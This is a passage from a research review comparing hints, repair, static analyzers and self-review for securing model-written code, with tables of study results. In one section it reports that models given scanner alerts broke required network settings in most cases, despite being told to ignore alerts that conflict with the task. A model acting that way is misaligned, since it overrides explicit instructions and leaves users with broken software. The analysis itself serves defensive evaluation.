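GPT-4o benefited a lot on all three sets. The six models not shown are open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and most changed little. The average for the seven models other than GPT-4o fell by 1.4 points on SecCodePLT and 0.7 on CyberSecEval, and rose by 0.5 on SecurityEval.

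The hints were less successful at preventing vulnerabilities of any kind. On SecurityEval, the share of programs with at least one flaw rose by an average of 1.2 points across the eight models. (The paper gives 9.4, which is the sum of the eight changes rather than their average.)

Hints often failed because they left out the target weakness. GPT-4o's hints listed it for 71% of the SecCodePLT tasks and 51% of the SecurityEval tasks, while those from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, listed it for only 18% and 9%. On SecurityEval, hints that included the target weakness lowered the share of programs with that weakness by an average of 10.8 percentage points, but hints that left it out raised that share by 3.4 points.

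Most of that rise came from GPT-3.5. The number of programs with the target weakness rose from 3 to 16 on the 70 SecurityEval tasks where its list omitted that weakness. The irrelevant hints may have distracted it from a risk it would otherwise have handled.

Vague hints can name the right weakness but still lead the model to the wrong fix. In a task that involved reading XML, one hint correctly named improper input validation but described it as a failure to check whether the user was allowed to read the document. A model that followed this hint might add a permission check and still accept malicious XML.

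Yan and colleagues argue that precision matters most on CyberSecEval, but that result depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Accurate hints lowered the rate of the target weakness by an average of 8.6 points, compared with 1.4 for all hints that named it. Llama 3.2 3B had only four programs with accurate hints, and the number of vulnerable ones fell from three to one. Without it, the averages are 2.7 and 2.2 points, so precision made little difference for the other models. The evidence for precise hints is stronger on SecurityEval, where they lowered the rate of the target weakness by 14.7 points.

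GPT-4o did almost as well when given only the official name of the target weakness as when given a longer hint written for the specific task. The share of vulnerable programs on SecCodePLT fell to 1.2% with the name and 1.1% with the hint. So for a strong model, most of the difficulty seems to be identifying the right risk.

The same study allows a partial comparison between warning a model before it writes code and having it repair the code afterwards. In the repair test, models revised their programs after receiving CodeQL's report.

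| GPT-4o | SecurityEval, target weakness | SecurityEval, any flaw | CyberSecEval, target weakness | CyberSecEval, any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 25.6% | 41.3% | 17.1% | 37.7% |
| Own hints before writing | 13.2% | 24.0% | 8.7% | 30.5% |
| Repair after CodeQL's report | 11.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% | 20.2% |

For GPT-4o, hints prevented the target weakness almost as well as repair removed it, but repair fixed far more of the other flaws. Weaker models benefited more from repair, for both the target weakness and the other flaws. Across all eight models, repair lowered the target weakness by 4.7 points on SecurityEval and 5.5 on CyberSecEval, while hints lowered it by 1.1 and 1.7.

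The table leaves out SecCodePLT because its repair figures contradict each other. They show that 9.7% of GPT-4o's repaired programs have the target weakness but only 6.8% have any flaw, which is impossible.

The comparison is biased towards repair, because the models were given CodeQL's findings to fix and CodeQL also graded the result. In a real self-review the model would have to find the flaws itself, so repair's advantage over hints would probably be smaller. A team can also use both, by having the model write hints first and then review the finished program.

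### What a sound repair test has to measure

None of these studies shows how often a repaired program is secure and still works. Rashidi's patterns and VC-Judge checked only for the original flaw. Yan and colleagues also counted other flaws that CodeQL could detect, but did not test whether the programs worked. Shukla and colleagues recorded whether each version still did its job, but reported only the security results.

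To show that a repair removed the original flaw, a study needs an attack that succeeds before the repair and fails after it. The study should also try other routes to the same flaw. In the SQL example, an attack through the user name would show that version 2 is still vulnerable, while an attack through the search box would not.

Testing whether the repaired program still works means running it on ordinary requests, including awkward but legitimate ones, such as one involving a customer named O'Reilly. The model shouldn't see these tests, or it may write code that passes them but fails on other requests. These tests would catch version 3 straight away, but they would catch version 4 only if two customers had items with the same name and the test checked that each saw only their own.

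New flaws are the hardest to measure because they can be of any type and appear anywhere in the revised program. The search for them should include at least one method that was not used in the repair, such as a different analyzer or a human reviewer.

The test also needs programs that were already secure, because a review can damage good code, as Codex's review of its own drafts did. A security study should report how many vulnerable programs the model fixed, how many working ones it broke, and how many secure ones it made vulnerable.

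## Do static analyzers and other scanners find more than self-review does?

Scanners are an obvious second check on a model's code because they don't share the model's training. Whether they find more flaws than the model does depends mostly on the type of flaw. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) cites comparisons in which models and analyzers made different errors and neither was consistently better.

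### Patterns and data flow

The simplest analyzers match patterns. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree, an outline of the program's structure, and runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep's rules look like fragments of code with blanks to fill in. A rule for the SQL example could flag any code that joins a string containing `SELECT` to a variable. That rule would also flag a query where the variable holds a table name fixed in the code, which no attacker can change.

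Taint analysis avoids that mistake by following data through the program. It needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, where that data can do damage.

```python
term = request.args.get("q")                               # source
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
rows = db.execute(query)                                   # sink
```

Here the search term comes from a web request, so the analyzer marks `term` as tainted. Joining it to the query taints `query` too, and the analyzer raises an alert when `query` reaches the database. The fixed table name wouldn't raise an alert because it doesn't come from a source. CodeQL stores the program in a database of its own and can follow paths like this through several functions.

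Lunghi and colleagues cite research showing that even mature taint analyzers raise false alarms and miss flaws, because fixed lists, such as the list of data sources to distrust, don't suit every kind of application. For example, if a company reads customer data through its own library and the list of sources omits that library, the analyzer will treat the data as safe.

Neither method helps with the order function that let any seller read every customer's order. The function passes the order number to the database through a safe query, but it has no rule limiting which orders a seller can read.

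### Solving for a dangerous number

For the image example, a tool can translate the size calculation into a formula. With records of 10,240 bytes and 32-bit sizes, the question is whether any count *n* satisfies

(10,240 × *n*) mod 2³² < *n*

A solver such as Z3 searches for a count *n* that meets the conditions. The value 419,431 works, because the remainder is only 6,144. If the tool also translates the division check from the safe version, it adds the condition *n* ≤ 419,430, and no solution exists. Unlike a test, this result covers every possible count.

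The solver's result depends on how much of the program the tool translates. If an earlier line limits uploads to 100 images and the tool doesn't translate that line, the solver will still report 419,431. The method also works only for flaws that somebody can write as a formula, so it can't find the exposed signing key.

### Searching for keys

Secret scanners look for keys in two main ways. The first is by format. Access key IDs for Amazon's cloud service, for example, are usually `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters and digits, so a scanner can recognise them with few mistakes. The signing key in the first section's example, `9f2c1e7ab04d5586`, has no such format, because whoever wrote the program made it up.

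The second way is by randomness. The usual measure is entropy, where *pᵢ* is the share of the string that character *i* makes up:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The signing key has about 3.9 bits of entropy per character, close to the maximum of 4 for hexadecimal text. Scanners commonly flag hexadecimal strings above about 3 bits and strings that use the whole alphabet above about 4.5, so a scanner would probably flag this key. But it would miss the fallback key `change-this-secret`, which has only about 3.4 bits per character, even though an attacker could guess it far more easily. File checksums look as random as real keys and cause false alarms.

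Many scanners also look for variable names such as `SIGNING_KEY`, which might catch the fallback. They can search a project's entire history too, and find a key that somebody deleted from the code but never replaced. A model that reviews only the current code can't find that key, but it can recognise a key of any format if the next line signs a token with it. There seems to be no published comparison of secret scanners with self-review.

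### Running the program

AddressSanitizer surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and checks every read and write against a map of the bytes the program may use. In the image example, the program receives 6,144 bytes and each record takes 10,240, so AddressSanitizer reports the error while the program is writing the first record.

Tests with three or 300 images would never trigger the error. A fuzzer, which runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs, would easily trigger it. On a 32-bit machine, only about one in 10,000 possible image counts is harmless, so a random count would almost certainly cause the error.

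*VulnLLM-R* (2025) credits fuzzing with raising no false positives and producing an input that triggers the flaw. The first claim is slightly overstated, since a crash may be harmless if no outsider can supply the input that causes it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that static analysis covers parts of a program that no test runs, but misses flaws that only a concrete input exposes. Flaws that cause no crash, such as the sellers' access to orders, need a test written specifically to find them.

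### The tool comparison in *Broken by Default*

Blain and Noiseux ran six existing tools on the programs from their self-review experiment.

| Tool | Programs scanned | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 in Python | 5 |
| Semgrep and Bandit together | 250 | 19 |
| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 |
| CodeQL | 90 with a solver-backed finding | 0 |

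Semgrep flagged two of the 90 programs for which Z3 had found a dangerous value, but only because those two also used `strcat`, a risky function for joining text. No tool reported an unchecked size calculation. Self-review flagged 70 of 89 programs in almost the same set.

The gap is very large, but the test was biased against the tools. It used COBALT, a detector that Blain and Noiseux's company sells, to determine which programs were vulnerable. COBALT therefore gets a perfect score by definition, and every other tool is scored on how closely it agrees with COBALT.

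*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) shows how much the source of the reference set matters. Its reference set comes from Snyk's own scanner, Snyk Code, which therefore scores 100%. The models look weak by comparison. They did worse on missing resource limits, insecure connections and repeated path-traversal flaws, among others.

The Z3 solver also contributes less than the phrase "formally proven" suggests. According to the paper, COBALT first finds an unchecked multiplication by matching a pattern, then has Z3 search for a value of *n* that makes the product wrap around, with no constraints on *n*. Such a value always exists when an item is larger than one byte, so the solver is bound to find one.

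Blain and Noiseux say the tools' failure is structural and not a matter of configuration. But if COBALT can find these lines with a pattern alone, a custom Semgrep rule could presumably find most of them too. Such a rule would raise many false alarms, which may be why the standard rule sets don't include one.

CodeQL was also at a disadvantage because, as Blain and Noiseux note, its overflow checks need either a path from a known source of untrusted data or a known unsafe pattern. A short function that takes *n* as an argument has no such source. CodeQL might do better on a complete program that reads *n* from a network connection.

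It is also unclear what the 22 Python findings among the 90 are. Python's integers grow as needed, so this kind of overflow doesn't happen in ordinary Python code, and the paper gives no other formula.

According to the paper's text, COBALT also flagged all 19 programs that Semgrep and Bandit flagged, but the table implies an overlap of only 11. If the table is right, the two tools flagged eight of the 88 programs that COBALT had passed. The flags on those eight could be false alarms, or the programs could contain flaws that COBALT missed.

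Even so, a team using these tools with their usual rules would have received no warning about any of the size calculations, while the model that wrote the code would usually have given one. That is an advantage for self-review if the warnings were useful.

### Does the result hold on 64-bit machines?

COBALT's overflow formula assumes that *n* is a 32-bit number and that the multiplication happens in 32 bits. Blain and Noiseux don't discuss 64-bit sizes, which most computers use today.

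One of their prompts asks for a C function that reads *n* integers from a file and returns them as an array. The typical result contains `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. On a 64-bit machine, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, so the program does the whole multiplication in 64 bits. What happens next depends on how it stores *n*:

- If *n* is an ordinary `int`, it can't exceed about 2.1 billion. The product is then at most 8.6 GB, which fits easily. A negative *n* turns into an enormous size, and `malloc` refuses the request. Either way, the program never gets a block that is too small.
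- If *n* is a 64-bit number, the flaw remains. A count of 2⁶² + 1 still produces a request for four bytes, and an attacker can supply that count if the program reads it from a file, as in the GGUF example from Databricks.
- If the program first multiplies two `int` values, such as a width and a height, that product can wrap around before it ever becomes a 64-bit size.

Some of the 68 C findings are probably harmless on a modern server, but the published figures don't show how many. For those programs, the tools were correct to report nothing, and the model's warning was at best a precaution.

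Blain and Noiseux's attacks provide little conclusive evidence. They write in their abstract that AddressSanitizer confirmed six findings with crashes, but only two of the six in their results are writes past the end of a memory block. The other four are an out-of-bounds read, an oversized memory request, a cracked password hash and an SQL injection.

### What the analyzers flagged on three benchmarks

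Lunghi and colleagues provide a better test of analyzers, because their measures of security don't depend on the analyzers themselves. They ran Bandit and Semgrep, the latter with 225 rules, on working programs from three sets of Python tasks:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with tests of function and security. Many of its weaknesses have no pattern that a rule could match.
- BaxBench contributes 84 web-server tasks. The researchers start each finished application and attack it.
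- RiskyPy has 73 tasks. Its creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution to it. A language model judges security.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The counts for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B combine three runs, so they can include the same task up to three times.

| Benchmark and model | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Precision | Share of programs insecure |
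|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 12 of 227 (5.3%) | 3 of 53 (6%) | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2%) | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 41 (41.5%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 68.0% | 61.2% |
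| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (36%) | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 60.0% | 56.6% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 85 of 105 (81.0%) | 54 of 76 (71%) | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86%) | 47.6% | 45.5% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers missed about 95% of the insecure programs. Their precision was 75% to 83%, about what flagging programs at random would have achieved, because most of the programs were insecure.

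The analyzers had high recall on RiskyPy, partly because of how its tasks were chosen. But they also flagged between 70% and 86% of the secure programs. This is close to what some models did in section 2, where they got high recall by flagging nearly everything.

Many of these false alarms occur because the task requires the flagged behaviour. BaxBench tells the model to let the server accept outside connections, and Semgrep's most frequent alert there flags this. Several RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a user-supplied address, which Semgrep also flags. In BaxBench, Semgrep presumably also flagged some exploitable applications for accepting outside connections and not for the hole that the attack used, in which case even the recall figures overstate how many of those holes it found.

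The RiskyPy precision figures are less certain than they look because the two engineers who labelled a sample of the programs disagreed widely. By the stricter engineer's standard, many of the alarms counted as false would be correct.

The results also cover only two fast analyzers with one standard rule set. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that more precise data-flow analysis, such as CodeQL's, could change the results. They also tested a self-review loop on the same tasks, but they scored the finished programs rather than what the review flagged, so there is no recall figure for self-review to compare with the analyzers'.

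### Evidence for models and evidence for analyzers

Some direct comparisons favour models, though the models were reviewing code they hadn't written. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) tested three models and three static analyzers on ten small C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.26 for SonarQube, 0.39 for CodeQL and 0.55 for Snyk Code. The models had higher recall, but their output was noisier and they often pointed to the wrong line.

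Each project had at most ten files, so all of it fitted into one prompt. Some of the vulnerabilities were outdated dependencies, which teams normally look for with a different kind of scanner. Both facts probably helped the models.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested detection on known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins. The model-based approach found three of the four. The free edition of Semgrep found none of them and reported 19 other issues, though better Semgrep rules might have changed the result.

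Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found errors by both static analyzers and language models. They checked 44 generated programs by hand and found that three analyzers (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) had each missed between 12 and 19 vulnerabilities. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had false-positive rates of nearly 50%. For example, Qwen flagged a program for leaking sensitive information through its log, although the program had no log.

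Dai and colleagues also found that results can vary widely with the choice of analyzer. CodeQL rated 99% of one set of programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%.

Cocenzo and Bento make the opposite case in *Security by Default?* In May 2026, they had GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write small web components with and without a self-review step, and counted the alerts from SonarQube, Semgrep and CodeQL. With self-review, the count fell by 87.5% in one case and rose by 198% in another. They advise developers to use several analyzers with taint tracking "rather than relying on model reflection".

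This argument is partly sound, because a self-review ends in a rewrite that nobody has tested, and something other than the model should check the result. But the figures don't show that analyzers find more flaws than models do, because nobody established which alerts pointed to real flaws.

The two extreme figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. SonarQube raised only nine alerts for all of Claude's programs without self-review, so the 87.5% drop must be a fall from eight alerts to one. The 198% rise is in CodeQL's alerts on Claude's Python programs, but CodeQL flagged 30 of 35 programs both with and without self-review. In the same two groups, Semgrep flagged 29 programs without self-review and 16 with it.

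Cocenzo and Bento point out that self-review tends to produce longer code, which gives an analyzer more to flag. The self-reviewed programs also started from a prompt that asked for secure code, so the review wasn't the only difference. The analyzers often disagreed with each other. Semgrep and CodeQL agreed on 69% of their verdicts, and the free edition of SonarQube, which has no taint tracking, agreed with CodeQL on only 25%.

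*Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) describes the evidence that models can beat analyzers as limited, mixed and dependent on context. That seems right, and the same is true of the evidence that analyzers can beat models.

### How much does a second check add?

A team doesn't have to choose, and a scanner with low recall can still be useful if it finds what the model misses. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, of which self-review finds 70 and a scanner finds 30. How many remain depends on the overlap:

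| Overlap between the two checks | Flaws that remain |
|---|---|
| The scanner finds only flaws that self-review also finds | 30 |
| The misses are independent | 21 |
| The scanner finds exactly the flaws that self-review misses | 0 |

The middle row comes from multiplying the two miss rates, 30% × 70% = 21%. If the checks have recall *a* and *b* and their misses are independent, the share of flaws that both miss is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If they are not independent, the share can be as low as 1 − *a* − *b* (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as 1 minus the larger of *a* and *b*.

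In Blain and Noiseux's test, the scanners could have added almost nothing to self-review. Self-review missed 19 programs, and Semgrep flagged only two in the whole set, so at least 17 would still have been missed.

The most useful number is therefore the proportion of flaws the scanner catches among those that survive self-review. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) come close to measuring this in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. Trained reviewers checked 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and improved, looking in each for the weakness its task was prone to. They found that 39% were vulnerable.

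| Flagged by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both | 30% | 76% |

(The abstract also says that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts were correct, but its recall and precision imply about 68%.)

Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs and CodeQL flagged 34%, with 30% flagged by both, so together they flagged about 58%. If their misses had been independent, they would have flagged 70%, so a second analyzer adds less than its own recall suggests. CodeQL flagged only about 9% of the vulnerable programs that Semgrep had passed. Lunghi and colleagues noticed a similar overlap between Semgrep and Bandit, which share rules for the most common patterns in that study's benchmarks.

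Still, 58% is a lot for flaws that remained after a self-review. If the same rate applied to the 30 flaws left in the example, about 13 would remain. But the tools also raised false alarms, and at least one of them flagged about 37% of the secure programs.

The 58% may overstate how much the model overlooked. GPT-4o may have noticed some of the surviving flaws but failed to fix them. The published rates also suggest that any alert on a vulnerable program counted as a hit, even if it concerned a different weakness. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might leave fewer of the textbook flaws that analyzers are good at finding.

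Self-review and static analyzers can miss the same flaw. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that should redirect users only to `example.com` but might accept `https://example.com@evil.com`. Browsers treat everything before the `@` as a user name and go to `evil.com`. GPT-4o repeatedly offered this code as secure, and neither analyzer flagged it. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the problem and fixed it.

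A scanner can also cover code that the model never looks at. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models working alone miss up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. Semgrep sells a product that uses static analysis to choose where the model looks, and claims that it finds 3.5 times as many real flaws as a model with a carefully written prompt. The figures come from Semgrep's own benchmark, but the idea is plausible because an analyzer goes through every file it is given and a model may not.

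### Cost, false alarms and repeatability

Scanners are cheap. The basic editions of Semgrep and SonarQube are free, and Gnieciak and Szandala list Snyk Code at $25 per developer per month in 2025.

Self-review isn't expensive either, although its cost varies. Lunghi and colleagues found that with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a self-review loop of up to five rounds used 1.0 to 1.2 times as many output tokens as plain generation, presumably because the model's first critique usually found nothing. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, it used 18.3 times as many, or about 8,100 tokens per program. At the 2025 price of GPT-4.1, those tokens would cost about 6.5 cents, plus the charge for sending the code back to the model each round. The wait grew from 2 seconds to 36 seconds.

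The time people spend on false alarms probably matters more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false alarms as a main reason developers ignore or abandon static analyzers. Models raise false alarms too. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test on 11 large open-source Python applications. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, but 86% of its reports were wrong. That is about seven reports for each real flaw, so an engineer who needs ten minutes to check a report would spend more than an hour for each real flaw found.

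This 14% precision isn't directly comparable with the analyzers' 52% and 67% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, because real flaws are much rarer in a large, mature application than in their test programs. An analyzer's precision would probably be lower in such an application too.

Scanners are clearly more repeatable than models. An analyzer with the same rules gives the same alerts for the same code every time, while a model's findings can vary between runs. In Semgrep's test, three runs with an identical prompt on one application produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings. In the WordPress study, the model-based approach detected even its best-covered flaw only 63% of the time. Running a review several times will therefore tend to find more flaws, but also produce more false alarms.

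Repeatability is especially useful after a team has found a flaw, because the team can write a rule for it that every later scan will apply to every file. Adding a sentence about the flaw to the review prompt may also help, but the model could still overlook the next instance.

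## Does a scanner's report help the model more than its own second look?

A team can ask a model to criticise its own code, or run a scanner and give the model the alerts to fix. Comparing the two approaches requires trying both on the same tasks and grading the results independently. Few studies have done this. Some blur the comparison by giving the model a scanner's findings and calling the procedure reflection.

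### "Reflection" with a detector's help

In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) tested whether models can make their own code safer by reflecting on it. Five open-weight coding models wrote programs for 1,404 tasks in eight languages, then revised each program three times. The average share of programs counted as secure rose from 70.74% to 79.43%.

| Model | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
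|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 72.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| Codestral-22B | 71.9% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 71.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 69.6% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.5% |

However, the revision prompt listed the CWE weaknesses that a static analyzer, the Insecure Code Detector, had flagged in each earlier draft, along with short hints. The models had this external feedback, so the gain doesn't show what they could have found by themselves.

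The same detector also graded the revisions, and nobody tested whether the programs still worked. The scoring counted any output that wasn't complete code as insecure. The revision prompt told the models to return only code, so some of the early gain may come from better-formatted output rather than fixed flaws.

Most of the insecure programs stayed insecure even when the model was given the detector's report of their weaknesses. The average share of insecure programs fell from 29.3% to 20.6%, a relative reduction of about 30%. The reduction was 43% for Qwen2.5-Coder and only 13% for OpenCoder. In the later rounds, only about 1% to 2% of programs went from secure to insecure after revision, according to the detector.

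Datta and colleagues also tried prompts without the detector, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and found no significant improvement over the first drafts. This suggests the detector mattered, but reasoning before writing code is different from reviewing it once it's finished.

Research on reasoning had a similar problem. By 2023 it was clear that reported gains from self-correction often depended on outside labels marking which answers were wrong. In Madaan and colleagues' mathematics test, for example, the self-correction loop barely helped until an outside source identified the wrong answers. With such labels, the model can revise the wrong answers and leave the correct ones alone. An accurate scanner alert can help in the same way with code.

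Self-correction can still work without outside help. Lunghi and colleagues found a large gain from plain self-review with a newer model, though only on one of their three benchmarks.

### Self-review and scanner feedback on the same tasks

Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of improving a program, each with a limit of five rounds. These three matter most here:

- Self-Refine is the ordinary self-review loop, with no scanner.
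- FDSP starts from Bandit's report on the finished program. The model puts the report into its own words, proposes several fixes and tries each of them until Bandit raises no more alerts.
- Steering intervenes while the model is still writing. Semgrep checks the code after every line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

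In the SQL example, Steering would delete the line that joins the search term to the query. The model would then write that line again, this time with a warning about injection in its prompt.

The table shows how each method changed the functional-and-secure rate, in percentage points. Bold marks the statistically significant changes.

| Benchmark and model | No feedback | Self-Refine | FDSP | Steering |
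|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.3% | +0.7 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 12.9% | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.4% | −0.2 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.8% | +1.2 | −4.8 | −1.2 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 10.3% | −0.4 | **−10.3** | 0.0 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 38.9% | −1.2 | **−36.5** | **−10.3** |
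| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5% | 0.0 | −4.1 | −2.7 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7% | −9.1 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5% | **+11.0** | **+13.7** | **+11.9** |

Only the last row shows significant gains, and the three methods perform almost equally there. DeepSeek wrote three programs for each of the 73 tasks, 219 in total. Without feedback, 115 worked and passed the security judge. Self-Refine raised that to 139, Steering to 141 and FDSP to 145.

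For this model and these tasks, a second look helped about as much as a scanner's report. That is a good result for self-review because RiskyPy contains only tasks on which an analyzer had already flagged a model's solution, so any clear advantage of scanner feedback should have shown up here.

But RiskyPy uses a language model to judge security. On the other two benchmarks, which use security tests or real attacks, no method produced a significant gain. Scanners had little chance to help on SecEvalPlus, where they flag only about 5% of the insecure programs. Self-Refine can look for any flaw, but DeepSeek passed the security tests on 33.3% of tasks both with and without it.

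DeepSeek may have learned the textbook flaws in RiskyPy better than those in SecEvalPlus. A visible precaution may also be more likely to pass a language model's review than to pass a test. The published results can't separate these explanations.

Lunghi and colleagues made 54 comparisons with the programs written without feedback, including comparisons for the methods left out of the table. Three showed significant gains and seven significant losses.

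### Safer programs or working programs

On RiskyPy, scanner feedback made more of DeepSeek's programs secure but also broke more of them. These effects offset each other in the functional-and-secure rate, which is why DeepSeek's three results look alike.

| DeepSeek on RiskyPy | Works | Judged secure | Both | Output tokens per program | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 445 | 2 s |
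| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | about 8,100 | 36 s |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | about 760 | 19 s |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | about 4,400 | 16 s |

Among the programs that still worked, the judge considered 85% of FDSP's secure, compared with 78% of Steering's, 71% of Self-Refine's and 55% of those written without feedback. A team with good functional tests might therefore prefer FDSP. The tests would reveal most of the broken programs, and the team could have the model rewrite them, whereas an insecure program that works can easily go unnoticed. The comparison may slightly overstate FDSP's advantage, since the programs it broke may have been the hardest to secure.

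The two Qwen models failed at self-review in different ways. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B changed very little. Qwen2.5-72B acted on its critiques, and the share of its programs judged secure rose from 42.0% to 55.3%. But the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 58.0%, so fewer of its programs both worked and were judged secure.

The methods that use a scanner are also more efficient. For DeepSeek on RiskyPy, self-review used nearly twice as many output tokens as FDSP and almost 11 times as many as Steering. Steering's advantage is smaller when measured in time, because it has to run Semgrep after every line and restart the model after every alert. It took slightly longer than FDSP.

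Self-review is especially wasteful when there is little to gain. On SecEvalPlus, it used 15 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's plain attempt and left the functional-and-secure rate almost unchanged. FDSP didn't help there either, but it used only 2.3 times as many tokens. Bandit raises few alerts on those programs, so FDSP usually stops early, while DeepSeek evidently kept writing feedback on its own code. When FDSP stops early, though, it leaves every flaw that Bandit can't detect.

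### When the alert contradicts the task

The large losses on BaxBench come mainly from the alert against accepting outside connections, which the tasks require.

In Steering, the prompt told the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the instruction had almost no effect. Lunghi and colleagues looked at the 83 cases in which this alert had appeared and the model's program had worked without feedback. The model removed the required network setting in 79 of them, and two of the three models did so every time.

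The models typically switched to an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Across all runs, Steering reduced the number of working applications on BaxBench from 245 to 182. FDSP broke even more, cutting the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked from 65.9% to 2.4% and leaving neither Qwen model with any working applications.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attacker could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but largely because many no longer accepted the attacker's connection. The share that worked and resisted the attacks fell too, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

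A model tends to respond to a scanner's false alarms by changing code that was fine, whereas a developer may ignore them.

Models don't act on every alert. When Semgrep flagged code for fetching a user-supplied address, which many RiskyPy tasks require, DeepSeek kept that behaviour in 53% of cases. Perhaps a wrong alert is easier to recognise when it concerns the program's main purpose rather than one setting at the end of the file.

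Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them. They also suggest requiring the model to either fix each alert or explain why the task requires the flagged code. That seems sensible, but they haven't tested it, and the model could probably use such explanations to dismiss real flaws as well as false alarms.

None of the models in this experiment could run their own code. A coding agent could start the server and check that it responds, but a check run from the same machine would succeed even with the wrong address. The fault would appear only after somebody deployed the application.

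### Which alerts a model can act on

Even when an alert is correct, the model has to be able to fix the flaw. Lunghi and colleagues recorded what happened after each type of Semgrep alert during Steering. The table counts the cases where the model turned an insecure program into a working, secure one ("fixed") and the cases where it broke a working program. In the remaining cases, the program was already secure or already broken, the alert stayed, or the program remained insecure in some other way.

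| What Semgrep flagged | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe XML parser | 30 fixed, 2 broken (of 99) | 9 fixed, 6 broken (of 99) | 0 fixed, 2 broken (of 33) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 21 fixed, 0 broken (of 33) | 2 fixed, 23 broken (of 63) | 0 fixed, 6 broken (of 19) |
| `pickle`, a data format that can run code when loaded | 7 fixed, 2 broken (of 12) | 3 fixed, 6 broken (of 14) | 1 fixed, 4 broken (of 6) |
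| A command passed to the system shell as text | 4 fixed, 5 broken (of 45) | 1 fixed, 3 broken (of 48) | 0 fixed, 5 broken (of 18) |

The XML alert can be fixed simply by replacing the standard parser with a safer library that works in much the same way. Removing `eval` is harder. A calculator program might use it to evaluate whatever the user types, including code that deletes files. Without `eval`, the model has to write its own code to interpret formulas. DeepSeek often managed this, but Qwen2.5-72B broke more than a third of the programs.

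Size doesn't explain the difference, at least within the Qwen family, since the model with 72 billion parameters did little better than the one with 14 billion. DeepSeek is newer and comes from a different company, so its advantage could have several causes.

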